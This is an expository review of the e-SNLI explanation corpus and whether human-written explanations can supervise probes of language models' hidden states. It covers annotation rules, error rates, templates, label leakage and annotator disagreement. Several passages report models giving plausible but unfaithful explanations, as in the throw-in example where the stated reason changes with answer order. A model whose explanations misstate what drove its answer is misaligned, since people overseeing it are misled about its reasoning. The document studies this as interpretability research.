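# Human-written explanation datasets as supervision for probes: e-SNLI and the limits of one definition of human reasoning

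## Explanations, probes and the claim to be tested

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or could be true or false (neutral), assuming the premise is true. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) took about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) and had crowd workers write down why each label was right. This produced an explanation corpus, a dataset that pairs items and labels with explanations in people's own words. Researchers have since trained models on these explanations, trained models to produce similar ones, and compared machine explanations against them. Some have also tried to use them to interpret what happens inside a model that wasn't trained on them. How much that can reveal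 depends on what the crowd workers' explanations record.

One e-SNLI item pairs the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" with the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and the crowd worker explained, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Most readers will accept this explanation at once, but the two sentences conflict only if they describe the same adult at the same moment. The worker left out that assumption, presumably because hardly anyone would think to mention it.

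### Three ways to explain one item

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and sorted them into highlights, free-text explanations and structured explanations. A highlight is the set of input words that an annotator marks as essential for the label. The highlight for the stick pair could be *holds*, *stick* and *empty-handed*. Highlights are short, and a program can compare two of them by counting shared words.

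Highlights, however, leave the reader to work out how the words connect, and for some labels they hardly work at all. Wiegreffe and Marasović give a neutral pair from e-SNLI in which the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts and the hypothesis says a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The highlight keeps only the words about a man running on the sidewalk, which aren't enough to recover the label. An annotator can't highlight the reason the pair is neutral, which is that the premise doesn't mention running.

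A free-text explanation is a sentence or two in the annotator's own words, and it can include information that isn't in the input. The stick explanation depends on this, because it connects the stick to the empty hands through the step of using hands, which neither sentence of the pair mentions. e-SNLI contains both highlights and free text, but it became well known for the free text. From here on, "explanation" alone means free text.

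Structured explanations follow a fixed form. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (Abzianidze, 2023) proposes several such forms for NLI, in order of detail. The simplest is a list of relations between words. "Many birds hover high" contradicts "few birds fly" because hovering is a kind of flying and *many* excludes *few*, so the list needs only those two relations. The stick pair would need only one, that holding a stick excludes being empty-handed.

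The most detailed form is a proof by failed counterexample. We assume that both sentences are true, break them into smaller statements, and look for a situation in which all of these hold. For the stick pair, one adult would have to have both something and nothing in hand, which is impossible, so the sentences contradict each other. The proof has to state explicitly that the two sentences are about the same adult, a step the crowd worker could skip.

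Structured explanations are easier to score because a program can check whether two lists of relations match. Abzianidze observes that with e-SNLI's free text, researchers usually draw 50 to 100 explanations and compare them with the machine's by hand. The tradeoff is narrower coverage, since Abzianidze's scheme handles only entailment and contradiction and leaves neutral pairs for later work.

### What explanation corpora are for

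Wiegreffe and Marasović name three uses for human-written explanations. One is to give a model more to learn from than labels alone, which is now often done without training. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put explanations, including e-SNLI's, into prompts alongside solved examples. Across six benchmarks and four models, the explanations often raised accuracy on classification tasks. Where both kinds were available, explanations written by a separate language model compared well with human ones, which casts some doubt on treating human explanations as the gold standard.

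Researchers also use the corpora to train self-explaining models, which output an answer and an explanation of it. For the stick pair, such a model should produce "contradiction" and a sentence about hands. Camburu and colleagues built several such models when they released e-SNLI.

The remaining use on the list, as a standard for judging explanations that machines produce, is still common. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer to it. They measured what share of the edits fell on words that human annotators had highlighted in e-SNLI and a set of film reviews. They treated a high share as a sign that the model relies on the same evidence as people.

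A fourth use of the explanations is as the target of a probe. Researchers freeze the model under study, record its activations as it processes a sentence pair, and train a second, smaller model to produce the crowd worker's explanation from those activations. They do not train the first model on explanations or ask it to explain anything.

### Hidden states and probes

Those numbers are the model's hidden states, also called activations. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces vectors of numbers that the next layer takes in. In one widely used NLI model, a version of DeBERTa, averaging these vectors over the words of the stick pair gives one vector of 768 numbers for each of the network's 13 levels, and people can't interpret these numbers just by looking at them.

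A probe is a small model that predicts some property from another model's frozen hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines it as a function *g* that maps *f*ₗ(*x*), the hidden states of the original model *f* at layer *l* for an input *x*, to a prediction of the property *z*. Researchers train *g* on a probing dataset, which pairs each input with the correct value of *z*. In Belinkov's example, *f* classifies texts by sentiment, and *g* predicts from its hidden states which words are nouns and which are verbs. If *g* succeeds on inputs it has not seen, the hidden states carry information about parts of speech, but this does not show whether *f* uses that information.

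In a text-generating probe, *z* is a written explanation and *g* produces it word by word. Two Stanford students, MacAvoy and Cheng, built one in *Probing Frozen NL Models for Alignment with Human Reasoning*, using e-SNLI as the probing dataset. For the stick pair, the probe's input would be the DeBERTa vectors and its target output would be the sentence about using hands. They kept the probe small and gave it no prior training on language, so that its output could come only from the hidden states and the e-SNLI sentences.

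A verbalizer does a similar job but uses a full language model instead of the small probe. The one in *Activation Oracles* (2025), for instance, takes another model's activations and a plain-English question about them. Such a system can already write, but *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) warns that its descriptions can be incomplete or factually wrong.

### Two scores for generated text

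One way to grade the sentences a probe writes is BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences in a generated text also occur in one or more reference texts. It usually ranges from 0 to 100. MacAvoy and Cheng used a version that counts sequences of up to two words.

The stick item shows what this rewards. If the crowd worker's sentence is the reference, deleting "not" from it leaves a sentence with nine pairs of neighbouring words, eight of which occur in the reference, although it now states that the adult is empty-handed. "Someone with a stick has something in their hand" is a good explanation, but only one of its eight word pairs ("a stick") occurs in the reference.

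Camburu and colleagues used BLEU to score one crowd worker's explanations against those of two others for the same items, and got 22.51. A self-explaining model scored 22.40. The researchers then read the model's explanations for 100 test items. Among the items the model had labelled correctly, they judged only about 35% of the explanations correct. They concluded that BLEU was not reliable for evaluating explanations in this task.

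Perplexity measures how well a model predicted a given text. The model reads the human explanation one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ )

where *N* is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing each time among ten equally likely words. The self-explaining model with the BLEU score of 22.40 had a perplexity of 10.58. MacAvoy and Cheng report an average loss of 10.170 for one of their probes, and the exponential of that is about 26,108. The two models chose from different vocabularies, about 12,000 words in one case and about 50,000 tokens in the other, so the exact ratio means little. The gap is still enormous.

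### Plausible and faithful

BLEU and perplexity compare a machine's explanation with a human one, not with what the machine did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked their field to distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what produced the model's answer.

Suppose a model labels a pair a contradiction because the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping", then generates the explanation that a man cannot sleep while riding a bicycle. The explanation is plausible and even true, but it is unfaithful because the model did not use the bicycle to choose the label. This shortcut is realistic. In SNLI, "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions, and Camburu and colleagues cite a model that got 67% of the labels right without seeing the premise.

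Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) reproduce an example of the mismatch in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*. A language model was asked whether it was plausible that the footballer David Silva "took a throw in". It answered that it was, because throw-ins are common in football. When the experimenters swapped the order of the two answer options, the model answered that it was implausible, because midfielders do not usually take throws. Either reason might satisfy a reader who saw only one of them, but neither mentions the order of the options.

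Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when a component learns from human explanations to generate text about a model's decision after the fact, its output will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful. This applies to a text-generating probe trained on e-SNLI. People cannot simply write faithful explanations for the probe to learn from because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could do that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

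The experiment by Kalyvas and colleagues shows that agreement with human annotators can rise while faithfulness falls. In one condition, they told the models to name the key evidence for their answer before editing the text. The edits then landed more often on words that humans had highlighted, but they were less faithful, because they changed the model's own answer less often. The two properties can also improve together, as they did in larger models in the same study. But agreement with human annotators cannot be used as a measure of faithfulness.

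Researchers have no settled way to measure faithfulness directly. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), left open how to verify that a generated explanation describes the model's decision process. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explains that the question is still open because a model's reasoning has no observable ground truth, so researchers cannot be sure whether their tests measure faithfulness or something narrower, such as whether the model's outputs agree with each other.

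### The claim and where it comes from

MacAvoy and Cheng wrote their report as a course project for CS224N, Stanford's course on natural language processing with deep learning. Under the heading "Need for Explanations", they write that their probe is "constrained by one definition of human reasoning", the one in e-SNLI's examples. They say this could make the probe harder to adapt to models for other tasks where no such explanations exist.

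The remark is two sentences long, and no experiment in the report tests it. The students did try their probe once outside NLI, on algebra problems, but they used a dataset that already included written solutions. Still, the worry is a good one, and it is an instance of a more general problem. Belinkov had noted two years earlier that anyone who trains a probe must decide in advance which property to look for. This makes the work depend on existing annotated datasets and favours properties that researchers already expect to matter.

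The students' remark runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The e-SNLI explanations may not record human reasoning, although the phrase "one definition of human reasoning" presupposes that they do. Camburu and colleagues showed each worker the label and asked why it held, so each explanation justifies an answer somebody else supplied. It may or may not resemble how a person would have reached that answer alone. Wiegreffe and Marasović add that no single definition of explanation covers every case, so even as justification, e-SNLI's style is one among several.

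The corpus determines what the probe is rewarded for, though not necessarily what it can learn. If the probe fails to reproduce the sentence about using hands, the hidden states may lack the information, the probe may be too small to write English, or it may have favoured the sentence about having something in one's hand, which training on a single reference sentence penalises. MacAvoy and Cheng took their probe's poor output as a sign that the models "may not be fully aligned with human reasoning", but that inference requires ruling out the other possibilities.

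The students claimed only that transfer, meaning the use of a probe on a task other than the one it was trained on, could become less easy without human explanations for the new task. A stronger claim would be that nobody can probe a model's reasoning on a task without such explanations. To defend it, one would have to show that researchers could not succeed by commissioning explanations for the new task, having a language model write them, applying the e-SNLI probe unchanged, or finding a method that needs no human explanations.

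## How the e-SNLI explanations were collected, and what audits found

The sentence pairs come from SNLI, for which crowd workers read a photograph's caption without seeing the photograph and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. As a result, the labels are roughly equally common, and every premise describes a single photographed scene. Camburu and colleagues later collected the explanations from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers saw the label along with the pair.

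### The instructions

Workers first made their highlights, then wrote an explanation using the highlighted words. The rules differed by label.

| Label | Words to highlight | What the explanation had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one in the premise; hypothesis words optional | Every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise |
| Contradiction | At least one in each sentence | One conflict was enough |
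| Neutral | At least one in the hypothesis, none in the premise | One unsupported detail was enough |

Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, explains why workers could not highlight premise words for neutral pairs. Workers tended to pick out details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, but those details have no bearing on the label. The ban made them start from what the hypothesis adds. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a dark-haired woman standing behind, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The worker wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." This gives one more reason than the rules required. It counts as fully correct even though it leaves out that the premise doesn't say the woman is young or playing. An explanation for a neutral or contradictory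 pair therefore gives a sufficient reason for the label, but doesn't show which other reasons the worker noticed.

The explanation had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words with the same spelling. Camburu and colleagues didn't require all of them because that might have led to ungrammatical sentences. The explanation also had to contain some words that the worker had not highlighted, since a correct explanation should state a link between the keywords. These two rules favour sentences that put a linking phrase such as "does not imply" between a few words copied from the pair.

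Workers also had to write explanations that made sense to someone who hadn't seen the sentence pair. Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women." The rule encourages general facts about the world, which makes the corpus a useful source of everyday knowledge. But Wiegreffe and Marasović caution against treating the rule as a requirement for explanations in general. Someone who can see the pair can understand the second explanation too.

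The web form rejected explanations shorter than three tokens and exact copies of the premise or hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues don't mention a question that let workers disagree with the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend including one whenever people explain labels they didn't choose, because an annotator who doubts the label can offer "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". Psychologists have run experiments on how people justify answers that aren't their own.

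### Error rates, and two figures that don't add up

Some workers got around the copying rule by putting both sentences into a stock phrase, such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" or "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed such phrases, 56 by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count, and flagged every explanation fewer than ten single-character edits away from one. They sent the flagged explanations, 11% of the total, back for rewriting.

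The filter missed some copying. For *NILE*, a study of a self-explaining model, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) dropped every training item whose explanation contained the whole premise or the whole hypothesis. This removed roughly 3% of the 549,000 training items, leaving about 532,000.

To measure quality, Camburu graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, from 0 for incorrect to 1 for correct. An entailment explanation that gave *k* of the *n* required reasons scored *k*/*n*. The error rate was 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction.

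Entailment explanations scored worst partly because they had the strictest rule. Workers had an incentive to write little, and many gave one reason when the pair needed several. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis is nearly a shortened premise, and workers simply paraphrased it. Camburu acknowledges in her thesis that this is not strictly an error, since such pairs contain nothing salient to explain, but graders counted it as one. The entailment figure therefore doesn't separate false explanations from incomplete or uninformative ones.

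The four error rates are hard to reconcile. SNLI has about equal numbers of each label, and the plain average of the three class rates is 12.06%, not the reported overall rate of 9.62%. The overall rate could be that low only if entailment pairs made up at most about 19% of the sample, which is almost impossible for a random draw of 1,000 from a balanced corpus. The thesis repeats the figures, rounded, without comment. Either the sample was unbalanced or one of the numbers is wrong. The safest reading is an error rate of roughly 10 to 12%.

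The other discrepancy looks like a typo in the e-SNLI paper, which reports that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each, with a standard deviation of 403. That would total 5.4 million explanations. *Dataset Card for "esnli"*, on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, lists 549,367 training, 9,842 validation and 9,824 test items. With one explanation for each training item and three for each of the others, the corpus has about 608,000. The thesis gives the average as 86, which would total about 544,000, close to the size of the training set.

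The correction matters because Wiegreffe and Marasović relied on the figure of 860 when they worried that too few people had written the corpus. They cite evidence that models can pick up individual annotators' habits when there is only one annotator for every 100 to 1,000 examples. The average of 86 explanations per worker is below that range, but the standard deviation of 403 means that the work was very unevenly divided. If both numbers are right, the author of a randomly chosen explanation wrote, on average, (403² + 86²)/86, or nearly 2,000 of them. So even with more workers than Wiegreffe and Marasović thought, much of what a model learns from e-SNLI may be the habits of a few hundred prolific ones.

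### Templates and label leakage

Many explanations still look alike after the filtering. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) lists 28 templates that match most of them: 13 for entailment (such as "X implies Y" and "X is a type of Y"), 6 for neutral ("not all X are Y", "just because X doesn't mean Y") and 9 for contradiction ("X is not Y", "cannot X and Y at the same time").

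The researchers needed the list of templates to test whether a self-explaining model contradicts itself. If the model explains a contradiction with "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously", they can put the same two words into an entailment template to get "Eat implies sleep". They can then search for an input that makes the model write that sentence. This method requires explanations with a regular form, and the model had learned to write such explanations from e-SNLI. On the SNLI test set, all but 2.6% of its explanations either matched a template or contained a "not" that could be deleted. The workers' sentences are probably more varied, because models tend to favour the most common phrasing.

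The templated explanations that passed the filter differ from those it caught mainly in how much text fills the template's gaps. One entailment item has the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck." The worker explained, "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." This resembles the template "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", and a close enough match would have been sent back for rewriting. The explanation passed because omitting the orange vest put it beyond the ten-character limit.

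Camburu and colleagues called the templates "a natural consequence of the task and the SNLI dataset" and noted that nobody had told workers to use them. They have a point, because an NLI label names a relation between two sentences, so a good explanation will often take a piece of each and state how they relate. Wiegreffe and Marasović agree, and advise dataset builders to run pilot studies first and, if good explanations share a structure, to build that structure into the form. But the instructions also encouraged templates by requiring workers to reuse highlighted words and add a link. Separating the two influences would require collecting explanations for the same pairs under looser rules.

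The templates cause label leakage, meaning that an explanation's wording alone reveals the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the explanation, without the premise or hypothesis, and it predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test set. Guessing would get about a third. A correct explanation need not reveal the label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park." But a worker could also explain the contradiction by writing that there cannot be no person in the park if a woman is there, which does reveal the label. e-SNLI's workers mostly chose wordings like this, and the requirement that explanations make sense on their own probably encouraged them.

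Kumar and Talukdar showed that leakage can let a model label pairs accurately even when the explanations it reads were written for other pairs. Their system had three generators, each trained on the human explanations for one label, so it produced an explanation for each of the three labels for every pair. Another model read the pair and these explanations and chose a label, with about 91.6% accuracy on SNLI's validation set. The researchers then replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair. A model that weighed the explanations should have done badly, but in three versions of the system, accuracy fell only to between 88.1% and 89.6%.

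The model had presumably used the form of each explanation to identify the label it supported, then classified the pair directly without using the explanation's content. Kumar and Talukdar retrained two of the versions, using mismatched explanations as examples to reject. The same swap then cut accuracy to 35.3% and 31.6%, about chance. Kumar and Talukdar warn that the model could still have learned other biases.

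The same danger applies to a text-generating probe. If the hidden states contain the label, the probe can output a suitable template without any information about how the model reached that label.

### Can a model explain without seeing the premise?

Besides the leakage from explanations to labels, SNLI has shortcuts from the hypothesis to the label, such as the word "sleeping" in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues tested whether these shortcuts also help a model write explanations. They trained two networks with the same kind of encoder on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to write the explanation. On the first 100 test items, the first network got 66 labels right, while the second network's explanations scored 6.83 points out of 100, with partial credit. Camburu and colleagues concluded that it is about ten times harder to get a correct explanation from shortcuts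 than a correct label.

Much of that gap has nothing to do with shortcuts. Picking one of three labels at random gets about 33 of the 100 items right, while almost no random sentence is a correct explanation. A fairer comparison is with a model that sees both sentences. The self-explaining model that Camburu and colleagues graded on the same 100 items labelled 80 correctly and explained about 28 of those correctly. Adding the premise raised correct labels by about a fifth, from 66 to 80, and correct explanations about fourfold. This ratio is rough because the two explanation models also differ in other ways, but it supports a weaker form of the original conclusion, that the premise matters far more for the explanation than for the label. The exact score of 6.83 is less informative, since the network's perplexity was still falling when the researchers stopped enlarging it for practical reasons.

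A model can explain its labels well and still have used shortcuts to choose them. In the model that saw both sentences, a classifier chose the label, and a separate part of the network then received that label and wrote a sentence to justify it. Camburu acknowledges in her thesis that this second part had no access to the classifier's inner workings. The test therefore shows that e-SNLI explanations are hard to fake without reading the premise, but it doesn't show why any particular model chose a label.

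### Mechanism, evidence and procedure

Explanations graded as correct can still differ in type. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) draws on psychology to sort the explanations in language datasets into three types.

A *proximal mechanism* describes how the label follows from the text, or at least the last steps of that inference. Suppose a text introduces the album *No Way Out* and then adds, "It was released on July 1, 1997." To explain why this supports the claim that the album came out in 1997, someone might point out that "it" refers to the album and that the date modifies "released".

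*Evidence* is only the relevant part of the input, in this case the two sentences about the album. Tan doesn't count evidence as an explanation because it leaves out how the evidence leads to the label. e-SNLI's highlights are evidence in this sense.

A *procedure* is a rule that someone could follow without understanding why it works. For example, to decide whether a text describes two people as married, one can check whether "and his wife" appears between their names. A programmer could turn that rule directly into code, but couldn't do the same with the explanation about the album.

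The e-SNLI instructions called for proximal mechanisms, and the sentence about the stick and the empty hands is one. Tan identifies two items where the worker gave none. In the first, the premise is "Men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival" and the hypothesis is "Men are attending a festival." The explanation, "The men are attending the festival," only repeats the hypothesis. It skips a step that needed a reason, since men who *appear* to be attending a festival might not be.

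The other premise is "Several bikers on a stone road, with spectators watching", and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The worker wrote that the spectators' presence "implies there is a bike competition". Even if it does, the hypothesis doesn't mention a competition. The sentence has the form of an entailment explanation, so a classifier that relied on form would probably label it correctly, although the reasoning doesn't explain why the premise entails the hypothesis.

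Two hand-picked items can't show how common such failures are, and Tan doesn't claim they do. Tan instead gives reasons to expect them. People who can give the right answer can't always explain it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few could describe what happens in the engine. Everyday explanations are also incomplete, because nobody starts from axioms and lists every deduction. On a task as easy as NLI, the worker may find nothing worth adding.

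### One explanation, step by step

The pickup truck item shows how much an acceptable explanation can omit. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, devised a strict test for such omissions. They took samples from three explanation corpora, using only entailment pairs from e-SNLI. For each pair, they translated the premise, explanation and hypothesis into formal logic and checked whether the hypothesis follows from the premise and explanation alone.

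In a simplified version of their notation, where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then", the item looks like this:

- Premise: ∃*x* ∃*y* (man(*x*) ∧ orangeVest(*x*) ∧ pickup(*y*) ∧ leansOver(*x*, *y*))
- Explanation: ∀*x* ∀*y* (man(*x*) ∧ pickup(*y*) ∧ leansOver(*x*, *y*) → touches(*x*, *y*))
- Hypothesis: ∃*x* ∃*y* (man(*x*) ∧ truck(*y*) ∧ touches(*x*, *y*))

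To get from the premise to the hypothesis, a careful reader needs six steps:

1. Both sentences describe the same scene at the same moment, an assumption that the stick explanation also left out.
2. A man in an orange vest is a man, so the vest can be ignored.
3. A man who leans over a pickup truck is touching it.
4. This man is leaning over this pickup truck, so he is touching it. The rule of inference here is modus ponens: given "if A, then B" and A, conclude B.
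5. A pickup truck is a truck.
6. This particular man is touching this particular truck, so *a* man is touching *a* truck.

The worker wrote down only step 3, and even that has to be read charitably. It is unclear whether the sentence covers every man and every pickup truck or just these two. As a universal rule it is false, because a mechanic can lean over an open engine with both hands behind his back. People do know that someone leaning over a truck usually rests a hand or a hip on it. SNLI's labels depend on this sort of ordinary expectation, which strict logic doesn't allow for.

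Step 5 is also a problem because nothing in the three formulas connects pickup(*y*) with truck(*y*), so the argument is formally invalid. Valentino and colleagues classify such arguments as "missing plausible premise", meaning that they would become valid if someone added a reasonable assumption. Their other categories are valid arguments, valid arguments with redundant premises, logical errors (such as confusing "some" with "all") and texts with no discernible argument. But if the annotator had represented the vehicle as truck(*y*) ∧ pickup(*y*) from the start, the same explanation would have been judged valid. Valentino and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves many such choices open.

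This affects how to read their main result, that most of the explanations they examined seemed coherent but were logically invalid. "Invalid" includes harmless omissions as well as real mistakes. The error rate of about 10% that Camburu reported doesn't conflict with this result, because Camburu checked whether each explanation gave the required reasons, not whether it formed a complete proof. e-SNLI's workers were following instructions when they left things out, because they had been asked not to spend time on what the two sentences share, such as the word "truck".

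These omissions limit what a successful probe could show. If a probe reproduced the worker's sentence exactly from a model's hidden states, that would be some evidence that the states contain a connection between leaning and touching, but no evidence about whether the model treats the two sentences as one scene or knows that pickups are trucks, because the worker's sentence mentions neither.

### Looser and stricter collections

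Other corpora suggest that e-SNLI's rules helped. CoS-E has explanations for about 11,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Its workers also highlighted words before writing, but they had fewer rules, none of which depended on the label. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović's review, "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" is the explanation for 529 questions in one version of the corpus, "health complications" for 134, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" for 522. Together these make up about 11% of the corpus. CoS-E's explanations also leak answers. In an earlier version, 58% of them contain the correct answer.

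Stricter formats leave fewer gaps but don't eliminate them. Valentino and colleagues give an example from WorldTree, a corpus of school science questions with explanations that average six sentences. Its creators and other experts wrote the explanations, not crowd workers. The question asks which trait of bean plants is *not* affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation lists six facts, including that seed type is inherited and that the environment affects acquired characteristics. It leaves out two premises needed for the answer to follow, that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics and that a trait affected by a *change* in the environment counts as affected by the environment.

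Abzianidze finds a similar limit in EntailmentBank, a set of up to 2,000 proof-like trees in which facts combine step by step into a conclusion. Each step is a small entailment problem, and the tree doesn't explain why the step holds. Trained annotators needed about 20 minutes for each tree. The trees cover only entailment, but even if they could handle contradictory and neutral pairs, covering SNLI's 570,000 pairs at that pace would take 190,000 hours. Abzianidze proposes having a theorem-proving program write the proofs instead, and estimates that it could realistically produce at least 20,000 from existing NLI datasets.

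## Studies that collect several explanations of the same item

A stricter format can close some of the gaps in an explanation, but it can't show whether another person would have explained the item the same way. e-SNLI allows that comparison for its validation and test items, which have three explanations each. Camburu and colleagues used the test items to calculate the low BLEU score of 22.51 between workers' explanations.

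The researchers also trained two models to write an explanation and then choose a label from it. These models scored 24.14 and 27.58 on the same measure, so their explanations overlapped with the workers' more than the workers' explanations did with each other. But when the researchers graded the models' explanations for 100 test items, only about 50% and 64% were correct.

The low overlap could mean that the workers gave the same reason in different words or that they gave different reasons, and BLEU doesn't distinguish between the two. *LiTEx* (Hong, Chen et al., 2025) reprints three e-SNLI explanations that show the problem. The premise describes a person working outside "with a pile of coconuts on the ground", and the hypothesis is "A person is near a pile of coconuts." One worker wrote, "With a pile of coconuts implies near a pile of coconuts." Another gave the same reason, that someone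 who is with the coconuts must be near them. The third wrote, "A person standing near a pile of coconuts would be standing outside," which doesn't explain the label.

"With a pile of coconuts implies near a pile of coconuts" contains seven different pairs of neighbouring words. Four occur in the sentence about standing outside, but only two in the sentence that gives the same reason.

### Sorting explanations by type of reasoning

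To look beyond differences in wording, Hong, Chen and colleagues sorted explanations into eight categories. Six cover reasoning from the text alone, and the other two cover reasoning that needs world knowledge.

| Category | What the explanation relies on |
|---|---|
| Coreference | Two expressions refer to the same person or thing |
| Syntactic | The sentences differ in structure but not in meaning |
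| Semantic | Words are related in meaning, such as synonyms or opposites |
| Pragmatic | A sentence implies or presupposes something it doesn't state |
| Absence of mention | The premise doesn't mention something in the hypothesis |
| Logical structure conflict | The sentences exclude each other logically |
| Factual knowledge | A plain fact, such as that fire is hot |
| Inferential knowledge | Norms, customs or typical causes and effects |

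One trained annotator applied the categories to the explanations of 1,002 e-SNLI items. As a check, a second annotator and the first both coded 201 explanations of other items. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.862. (Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.)

The explanations fell into more than one category for 613 of the 1,002 items (61.2%), although all the workers were explaining the same label. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. Neutral explanations may look more uniform because so many of them point to something the premise doesn't mention.

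The 61.2% measures differences in type, which aren't quite the same as differences in reason. The annotator put the two coconut sentences that give the same reason into different categories, semantic and inferential knowledge, and also put the sentence about standing outside under inferential knowledge. The *LiTEx* guidelines classify "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" as a logical conflict and "Tall and short are not the same" as semantic, though most people would probably say that these make the same point.

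The researchers also split some long explanations into parts, which raised the total from 3,006 to 3,108 and made some items more likely to span two categories. This can't explain much of the result. Even if each of the 102 extra parts had turned a uniform item into a mixed one, 511 items (51%) would still have been mixed without the splitting.

The categories can also group different reasons together. For the neutral pair about the child in the swing, one person could object that the premise doesn't describe the woman as young, and another that it doesn't describe her as playing. Both would count as absence of mention. The categories are therefore a rough measure, but they do capture real differences, because explanations of an item were less similar when they spanned more categories.

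Many of these differences would not show up in highlights alone. In another *LiTEx* example, two people highlighted the same words, *sweatshirt* and *tank top*. One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

### Disagreement about the label

In e-SNLI, all workers explaining the same item were given the same label, so they could differ only in how they explained it. When people choose labels themselves, they often choose different ones.

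Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, sampled 500 sentence pairs from five NLI datasets, including SNLI, and showed each pair to 50 people. People used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was to be true, instead of picking a label. If disagreement were only noise, the answers for each pair should scatter around a single true value. The researchers therefore fitted two models to most of the answers, one with a single peak and one that could have several, and tested both on ten answers they had held back.

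Allowing several peaks made no difference for most pairs, but where it did, it nearly always improved the predictions. On those pairs, people's answers fell into separate groups, and the held-back answers showed the same split.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 items from SNLI's development set on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of these items, or 3.78% of the whole development set. Most SNLI labels therefore look reliable, but if the training set has the same overall rate, around 20,000 of its labels are not what most people would choose.

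In one of the changed items, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." SNLI labels it entailment, on a vote of three to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. An e-SNLI worker assigned this item would have had to explain why wearing headphones means that she is listening to music. A model trained on that explanation would learn to justify an inference that few of the new annotators made.

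### Letting people explain their own labels

Two later datasets let the same person choose the label and explain it. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) built LiveNLI from 122 items in MultiNLI, which resembles SNLI but takes its premises from letters, fiction, phone calls and other sources. They chose 110 of the items because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Their 48 annotators wrote at least ten explanations for each item. Even on the other 12, which the earlier annotators had labeled unanimously, some people chose different labels and gave legitimate reasons.

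Annotators often disagreed because they were answering different questions. One hypothesis says that the commentator George Stephanopoulos has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators judged whether he has a large following, while others assumed he does and judged whether his stance on air strikes was the reason. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in 28 of the 122 items. Assigning the label in advance, as e-SNLI does, hides the pattern, because a worker who has to defend "contradiction" will look for a reading of the sentence that supports that label.

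Annotators also chose the same label for different reasons. In one pair, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter, when everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the premise is about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive.

Jiang and colleagues found such cases in only about 13% of items, compared with 61% in *LiTEx*. One would expect a higher figure, because their items had more explanations each and came mostly from sentence pairs on which people disagree. The gap probably comes from the definitions, since Jiang and colleagues counted explanations as different only if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions.

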